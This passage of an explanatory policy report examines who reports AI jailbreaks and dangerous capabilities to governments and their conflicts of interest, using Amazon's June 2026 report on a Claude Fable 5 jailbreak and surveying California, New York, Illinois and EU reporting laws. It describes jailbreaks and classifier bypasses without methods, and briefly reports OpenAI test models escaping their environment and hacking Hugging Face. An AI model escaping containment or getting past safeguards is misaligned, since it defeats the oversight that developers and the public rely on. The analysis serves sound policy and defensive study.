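# Who should report dangerous AI capabilities and safeguard failures to governments, and under what conflict-of-interest rules

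## What is reported, who finds it, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and fit them with safeguards before release, but the tests miss things. People inside and outside those companies later find that a model can do something unexpected or that users can get round its safeguards. Some of these findings matter to governments because they concern cyberattacks or weapons. There is no settled rule for whom the finders should tell, and few of them are disinterested. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business.

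### Capabilities, safeguards and jailbreaks

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could materially help cause severe harm. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. "Dual-use" means that the same ability can serve good and bad ends. For example, a model that can find a weak spot in a hospital's booking software could help the hospital fix it or help an attacker exploit it.

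Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought such definitions were too vague. A vague definition may lead a company to send an agency too many trivial reports because it fears liability, or to send none because it is unsure whether legal protections cover them.

Safeguards are measures that the developer (the company that builds the model and can change it) uses to limit the public's access to a capability. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block suspect ones), limit who gets access, and monitor use afterwards. A safeguard failure occurs when these measures do not block a harmful use. This can happen without any trickery. A harmless example is a homework tutor that should only give hints but gives the full answer to a pupil who simply asks for it.

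Products built on the same model can have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released one model as both Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer and is for a small group of cyber defence partners. A report on what the underlying model can do concerns both products, but a report that somebody got past Fable 5's classifiers concerns Fable 5, and its importance depends on what the bypass made accessible.

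A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, which may be trivial. For example, Anthropic does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, because it publishes those instructions anyway. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of behaviours. A pupil might use a narrow jailbreak to get the homework tutor to solve one type of algebra problem, or a universal one to get every answer in every subject.

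There is no settled definition of how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as "universal." *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats universality as a matter of degree, ranging from a single prompt, to many prompts in one field, to many prompts across several fields. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* uses the word for a method that unlocks a wide range of capabilities within one field, cyber. The claim that a model has no known universal jailbreak is therefore ambiguous unless the writer defines the term.

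### Why these are not ordinary bug reports

A programmer can fix an ordinary software bug by correcting the code, but AI safeguards rely on machine learning, which estimates the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests from examples. As CNAS explains, no such estimate is perfect, so some forbidden requests will always be treated as permitted. Anthropic calls full resistance to jailbreaks "probably impossible" and concedes that software flaws are easier to find and patch. Defences are improving, and in January 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of a new defence. But in April the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

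Single jailbreak techniques are easier to fix. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in the subject.) The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also wrongly flags more coding requests. "Fixed" therefore usually means that the developer has blocked one method of attack, with some inconvenience to ordinary users.

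When a model has a dangerous capability, there may be nothing to patch. The developer can withhold the model, but another company may soon train an equally capable one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want reports to reach a wider group of "defenders", including the agencies that protect power grids and the companies that synthesise DNA to order.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model can also work on another's. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a responsible researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations about one flaw, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more. They built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that prepares one report for many recipients. In the research behind the tool, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared twelve reporting systems and found little evidence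 that developers share reports with competitors, even where their models could plausibly have the same weakness. In cybersecurity, a neutral coordinator receives reports, contacts all affected developers and sets the timetable. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software since 1988, and FLARE-AI now connects to its reporting system.

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but not always. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research in which combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A finder cannot tell from failures in two models whether the other two developers have the same problem.

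Severity is harder to judge for AI models than for software, because it depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, attackers would have gained a great deal. The same behavior today would give them nothing, since every scanner detects the flaw. A finder who has tested only one model therefore cannot say how serious the finding is.

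Assessors can also disagree about how much a chatbot adds to existing tools. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, ran covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the chatbots assembled existing information into workable attack plans within hours, work that would otherwise take weeks or months. Assessors will see little gain for an attacker if they ask only whether the facts were already public, but a large one if they count the time saved.

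Finally, a report can do harm. Anyone who reads a powerful jailbreak on social media can use it until the developer responds. Longpre and colleagues add that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not keep one. For sexual images of children, even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Cybersecurity researchers limit the risk of misuse through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first privately tells the party that can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. The agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo. It keeps the method from criminals but can also keep an embarrassing result from the public, so it matters who asks for it and why.

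### The finders and their stakes

O'Brien and colleagues name four types of finder: developers' own test teams, evaluators under contract, independent researchers and government testers. Their list, which they did not intend to be complete, omits customers, investors and rivals, and it classes the companies that supply computing power as defenders. The fuller list below gives the incentives that follow from each finder's position, but does not show whether people act on them.

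| Finder | What it can see | Which way its stake pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The whole model, internal tests, versions without safeguards, records of use | Understate or delay when a finding threatens a launch; perhaps overstate raw capability, which also advertises the product |
| Employee | Internal results and decisions, often only those of one team | Keep quiet to protect a job or shares; leak or overstate after a dispute |
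| Contracted evaluator | Whatever access and time the contract allows | Understate or delay to win the next contract |
| Government tester | Models before release, if the developer agrees; secret intelligence on threats | Overstate to show the agency is needed; understate to keep access or to suit policy |
| Cloud host | The model as it runs on the host's service, and some of how customers use it | Understate to protect sales; overstate if it also builds competing models |
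| Customer | The model's behaviour in the customer's own products | Delay while its business depends on the model; overstate in a quarrel over price or liability |
| Investor | What the company tells its owners, plus the public product | Understate or delay to protect the value of its stake; leak if it has bet on a fall |
| Rival | The public product, and its own models for comparison | Overstate or leak; keep quiet if its own model has the same weakness |
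| Independent researcher | Usually the public product only | Overstate or publish early for credit or payment; keep quiet for fear of reprisal |

The finders who see the most tend to depend on the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the leading developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who tests, who pays and what is made public. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with access like an employee's. That lets evaluators see more, but Kalkar and colleagues note that tensions over publication have already begun. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes, as minimum terms for such arrangements, that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts and refuse payment that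 depends on the result. An evaluator on a fixed fee may still want to be invited back. Experts with no stake are also hard to find, since many of those who understand the most advanced models own shares in the companies that make them, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out.

Government testers are in a better position but are not fully independent. OpenAI describes its testing agreements with the UK institute and with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISSI since autumn 2026), as voluntary. A tester that relies on a company's consent has a reason to stay on good terms with it. GAO avoided relying on consent by testing covertly, but its testers set off the safeguards, had to get past refusals and suspended accounts, and could not look inside the models.

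Independent researchers risk losing access or facing legal threats if they probe a model, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), and these risks encourage them to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the opposite temptation, to publish for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick fix. They also cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid channel.

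Commercial finders can have several stakes at once. A cloud company that hosts another developer's model and also builds its own earns money when the hosted model sells and may win customers when that model fails. Readers who know that a finder has such stakes have good reason to check its report, but they can't tell from this alone whether to adjust their estimate of the danger up or down.

### Three conflicts of interest

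The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. For AI reports, the primary interest is an accurate and prompt account of the danger. Secondary interests include revenue, share prices, careers and fame. A conflict exists even if the secondary interest never affects anyone's judgement. Outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and people competent to check a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Rules tend to focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition, not because it corrupts more.

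*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that an interest becomes a conflict only when other people rely on the judgement of whoever holds it. A company that criticises a competitor's model at a trade fair has only an interest, but it has a conflict if an agency relies on its technical findings when deciding whether to restrict the model.

The finder's conflict of interest affects what a report includes, when it is sent and who receives it. The developer has a different conflict, because it normally grades reports about its own product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers benefit from understating the findings, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. Fear of lawsuits may add to this, because a written record of a known risk can later help a plaintiff prove negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then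 called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This does not prove a motive, since an understaffed inbox could have the same result. A developer with a conflict can also be right. Anthropic was judging its own product when, in its statement on Fable 5, it called the findings minor and said other public models could match them, but its later tests on weaker models supported that.

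The receiver of a report can also have a conflict of interest. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a paper on lessons from tobacco, distinguishes individual conflicts from institutional ones, in which another body's interests may distort an organisation's main purpose. An agency that tests AI models risks an institutional conflict if it needs the developers' help to do so. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised the US government early access to models, technical staff to work beside its evaluators and a significant allocation of computing power. This support should improve the testing, but it also gives the agency something to lose if it falls out with a company it has to judge.

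An agency may also have conflicting duties, such as promoting an industry and protecting the public from it. The National Academies call a clash between two legitimate duties a conflict of obligation, as distinct from a conflict of interest. An official who owns shares in a developer can step aside from the decision, which is called recusal, but a department cannot resolve a conflict of obligation this way because it must carry out both duties.

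### From discovery to response

Reporting involves six steps: discovery, a duty or permission to report, a route, verification, a judgement of severity, and a government response. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate most of these with a hypothetical case. Partway through training, a developer discovers that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure on its own. The developer reports this directly to a government coordinator, which passes the report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA verifies the result, judges it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. The developer then tightens its security, and federal agencies work with it to find and patch the weaknesses before an adversary has a similar model.

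Everyone in that story cooperates, but each step gets harder if the finder is a rival. A contract or the developer's terms of use may forbid the test or the report. The rival can pick the receiver most likely to act. Verification may need access that only the developer can give, and the rival has a reason to overstate the severity while the developer has a reason to understate it. CNAS proposes a standing government process to take in jailbreak reports, reproduce them, assess their severity and match the response to the risk. This would help once a report arrives, but whether the finder may send it, and to whom, must be settled before then.

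Cybersecurity researchers, rival companies and neutral coordinators have passed flaw reports to one another for decades. Companies also run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws on terms the company sets, and the law on these programmes deals with what finders may still say after they are paid. In life-science research, committees review work whose results could themselves be dangerous and may have no equivalent of a software patch.

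## The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and took it offline that Friday evening, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. In between, researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it. Most accounts of those four days rely on unnamed sources close to one side or the other, and they conflict on some important points.

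### From release to shutdown

Anthropic told officials several times that it planned to release Fable 5 and met no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic said that it had explicit approval.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) give the fullest chronology in *The week that changed AI*. Amazon's researchers were stress-testing the new model when they found a jailbreak that, by their account, gave users information they could use in a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, which is the usual first step in coordinated disclosure. Anthropic can't have had long to respond, since the model had been public for only two days when the White House heard of the problem.

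Kahn (2026) noted in *Fortune* that it is unclear why Amazon was testing the safeguards or exactly when it contacted Anthropic. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was at least partly answering a request, so its decision to speak reveals less about its motives.

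On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat that AI-driven attacks pose to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, describing the jailbreak but also saying he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

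Officials and Anthropic disagree about how Friday 12 June began. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. In the calls that followed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

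Anthropic received the written directive at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Quartz (2026) reported that President Trump had personally authorised the restriction. The government counts giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

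The letter was meant to cause the worldwide shutdown. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models down, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

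### Amazon's stakes

From 2023 to June 2026, Amazon invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and GeekWire reported plans for as much as $20 billion more. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on the holding in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The investment site INDmoney reports that Amazon's June 2026 filing valued the holding at $190.4 billion, about half in non-voting preferred stock and half in convertible notes. A 1% fall in that value would cost Amazon $1.9 billion on paper.

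Anthropic has since applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), the filing projects that Amazon will own 14.7% of the company's stock after the offering, generally without votes. Amazon could therefore lose a lot of money from a mistake at Anthropic that it generally has no vote to prevent.

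Amazon's cloud business also sells Claude to companies through its Bedrock service, and Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion with that business by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Cloud marketplaces, including Amazon's, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A host loses sales when a model is shut down, but if it knows of a weakness and says nothing, it may be blamed if an attacker later uses the model through its service.

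As a customer, Amazon was among the first 12 partners in Project Glasswing, which gives cyber defenders access to Mythos so they can find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Such a customer wants to keep its access to the model, but it also has to defend its systems against anyone else who gains the same abilities.

Finally, Amazon competes with Anthropic. It trains its own family of models, Nova. It is also due to supply OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, with two gigawatts of computing capacity on its Trainium chips from 2027 (Ehsan 2026, *$960 Billion*). Customers who lose confidence in Anthropic might move to Nova or OpenAI.

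Amazon's largest documented financial interests gave it a reason to keep quiet. People generally give more credit to witnesses who speak against their own interest, and the report deserves some credit for that reason. But this reasoning holds only if Jassy expected the report to hurt Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he foresaw export controls, though he almost certainly knew that relations between Anthropic and the administration were tense. If he expected the problem to be fixed quietly, reporting it would have cost Amazon little and might have pleased a government that buys its cloud services.

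Nobody has established Amazon's motive. The company has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. One engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some Amazon employees had joked that the company "snitched".

### The dispute over severity

Anthropic and the officials were partly answering different questions. Anthropic asked what the bypass had released. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic believed the Amazon researchers had bypassed the classifiers only for requests within this margin, so a safeguard had failed without releasing anything dangerous.

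Officials were more concerned with whether the safeguards would hold. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic had said that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for general release. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

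Anthropic tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce this. These results are good evidence that the examples in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have done with the same method. Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, because it ran the tests itself while preparing to sell shares.

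Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. On 12 June it wrote that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, but it left out the exploit demonstration, which it described on 30 June. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the company was worried mainly about the model's ability to write such demonstrations. Anyone relying on the first statement would therefore have missed what reportedly worried Amazon most. The omission doesn't prove that the finding was grave, though, because security teams routinely use these demonstrations to understand and test flaws.

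The administration based its case more on who had made the report and how Anthropic had reacted than on technical detail. On 13 June Sacks wrote that a "highly credible, trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account was at least partly second-hand. He had previously accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation.

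A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially held that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Officials had an obvious interest in the first account because they had just shut down a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the second.

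Anthropic gave Amazon's report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report warranted. In her view, the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day, and the model had behaved as intended.

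Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) quotes. But Anthropic chose her, her company sells vulnerability services, and she had spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. These facts don't make her reading wrong, but Anthropic could probably have predicted her view of the controls before asking her.

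Officials did not address the substance of what she said. Axios reported that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and disliked the praise she received from Chris Krebs, whom Trump had dismissed as head of the federal cybersecurity agency after the 2020 election. Her politics have no bearing on what Amazon's report contained. In future cases, experts who expect similar treatment may be slower to review a disputed finding in public.

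Other security professionals mostly agreed with her. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter with nearly 150 signatures asking the government to lift the controls. The signers argued that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other companies' models could do similar work. They also argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were improving.

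The letter is better evidence about the harm from the order than about how severe the bypass was. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that her fellow signers had not yet read the report and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. Many of the signers work with these models, and some worked for companies with a stake in the outcome, such as Google, which owns part of Anthropic and also competes with it.

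Two government bodies, CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing centre) and the National Security Agency (NSA), had both technical skill and access. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but gave no results. The official also said that CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the agencies thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed, though each account comes from a party to the settlement.

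### Other causes and legal doubts

Amazon's report may have led officials to take a step they were already considering. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to *Washington Post* reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise. The government had approved 111 trusted organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

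The White House says it first threatened export controls over this a couple of weeks before the Amazon report. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut off access without any such threat. Some news reports identified the company involved as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House issued the directive partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how the White House had learned of it, and Anthropic said that officials never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak. Mythos 5 was restored first to US organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its partners abroad, which is consistent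 with a concern about foreign access.

The administration had also quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court. Sacks and a White House official denied that this dispute was connected to the export controls. But one source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if perfect jailbreak resistance proved impossible, the answer might simply be a change of attitude at Anthropic, which suggests that the problem may not have been purely technical.

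An official told Axios that the order covered only one company because no other model had reached the level of Mythos. But Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every leading developer's models.

The legal basis of the directive was uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". He told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers Congress never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially where users only send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech, which raises a constitutional question. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the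 controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

### The settlement

Anthropic consulted the government in training the new classifier, which now stops almost every use of the reported technique. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Both sides compromised. Anthropic closed a gap that it said had exposed only routine defensive work. The government accepted safeguards that someone will eventually bypass, although according to press accounts it had wanted safeguards that were impossible to bypass.

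Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. She was half right, since the classifier stops the technique but causes more false alarms. She later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and to notify "appropriate government counterparts". It will share the safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them, and will pass on its reports about attackers before publishing them. These promises are voluntary and have no deadline, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. The company also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which means Amazon is helping to write the scale that developers and officials may use to grade findings like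 its own. Anthropic also opened a programme through which researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to settle, whatever it thought of the finding. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed Anthropic's share offering, as could the risk of the government switching off its models again. Anthropic's agreement to a fix is therefore poor evidence that the bypass was serious.

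### The steps that had no rule

No rule specified which part of the government Amazon should approach. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing. He heard about the jailbreak because Jassy happened to be on a call with people who suggested contacting him. An executive order of 2 June had provided for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the government was still setting it up. An independent researcher with the same finding would not have been on a call with the White House and able to mention it.

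No rule required the callers to declare their interests either. A declaration from Amazon might have added little, because its investment in Anthropic was well known. The other five or more companies are more troubling because the public does not know who they were, whether they had tested the model themselves or were repeating what they had heard, or whether they compete with Anthropic. Their calls would have strengthened the case for acting quickly if each company had made its own findings, but would have added almost nothing if they were all about the Amazon report.

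Nobody was required to reproduce the finding or try the same requests on other models before the government acted. Comparing models this way takes days at most and helps show how much an attacker gains. The developer made the comparison and published the full results 18 days after the directive.

Anthropic could reply only by telephone, through its executives. By its account, officials gave it 90 minutes, a letter without specifics and only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It says that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The process for restoring the model was just as informal, with the heads of various agencies approving the changes one after another. OpenAI, which was waiting to release GPT-5.6, could not follow those talks and was holding its own daily technical discussions.

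## Who must report and who may report under current law

Several laws require AI developers to report some dangers, but no rule specified which official Amazon should call about Fable 5. As of December 2026, two of these laws are in force: California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All four require the company that built the model to report, and they mostly cover harm that has already happened, so they usually don't apply to a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused.

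### Developers in the United States

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, applies to companies that train "frontier models". It defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A very capable model trained with less computation is exempt. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

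Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

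A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

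A jailbreak that has harmed nobody fits none of SB 53's four categories. The first three require harm, and the fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, not a user manipulating the model. Anthropic therefore had no duty under that law to tell California about Amazon's finding, however serious it was.

A newly found capability is not an incident either, although the state may still learn of it, more slowly, through two other duties. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. If an outsider discovers a dangerous capability a week after release, neither duty requires the developer to tell the state promptly.

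The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). To use this exclusion, a developer can cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a competitor's chatbot that gives them. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 was that other models could do the same things.

The first big test of the reporting threshold came in late July 2026. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack triggered no disclosure rule in California, and OpenAI made it public voluntarily (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State officials said that it did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover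 the first rogue AI hacks*). A break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion is hard to fit into the first three categories.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which closely matches what had just happened to OpenAI. The change would make the law cover another such hack, but would do little about jailbreaks of models already on sale.

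The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out November recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The change would help with cases like Fable 5 only if legislators extend the definition of "incident" to events that have not yet caused harm.

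New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, took its final form in March 2026. It uses the same size thresholds as SB 53 and nearly the same definition of an incident, so it too does not cover harmless jailbreaks or new capabilities. The main difference is how quickly developers must report. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), they will have 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they will also have to alert police or a public safety agency within 24 hours.

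In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. So a company cannot postpone the deadline by leaving its internal investigation open. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the period began.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The law draws heavily on the other two, so it probably does not cover a harmless jailbreak either. Developers will have 72 hours to report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois also requires independent audits of the largest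 developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as their start date, a year after reporting begins.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no fine under California's penalty provision. New York will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

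### Developers in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

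- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU rules set no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face hack, although California had judged the same event to be below its threshold.

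The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed, while Meta refused. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
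|---|---|
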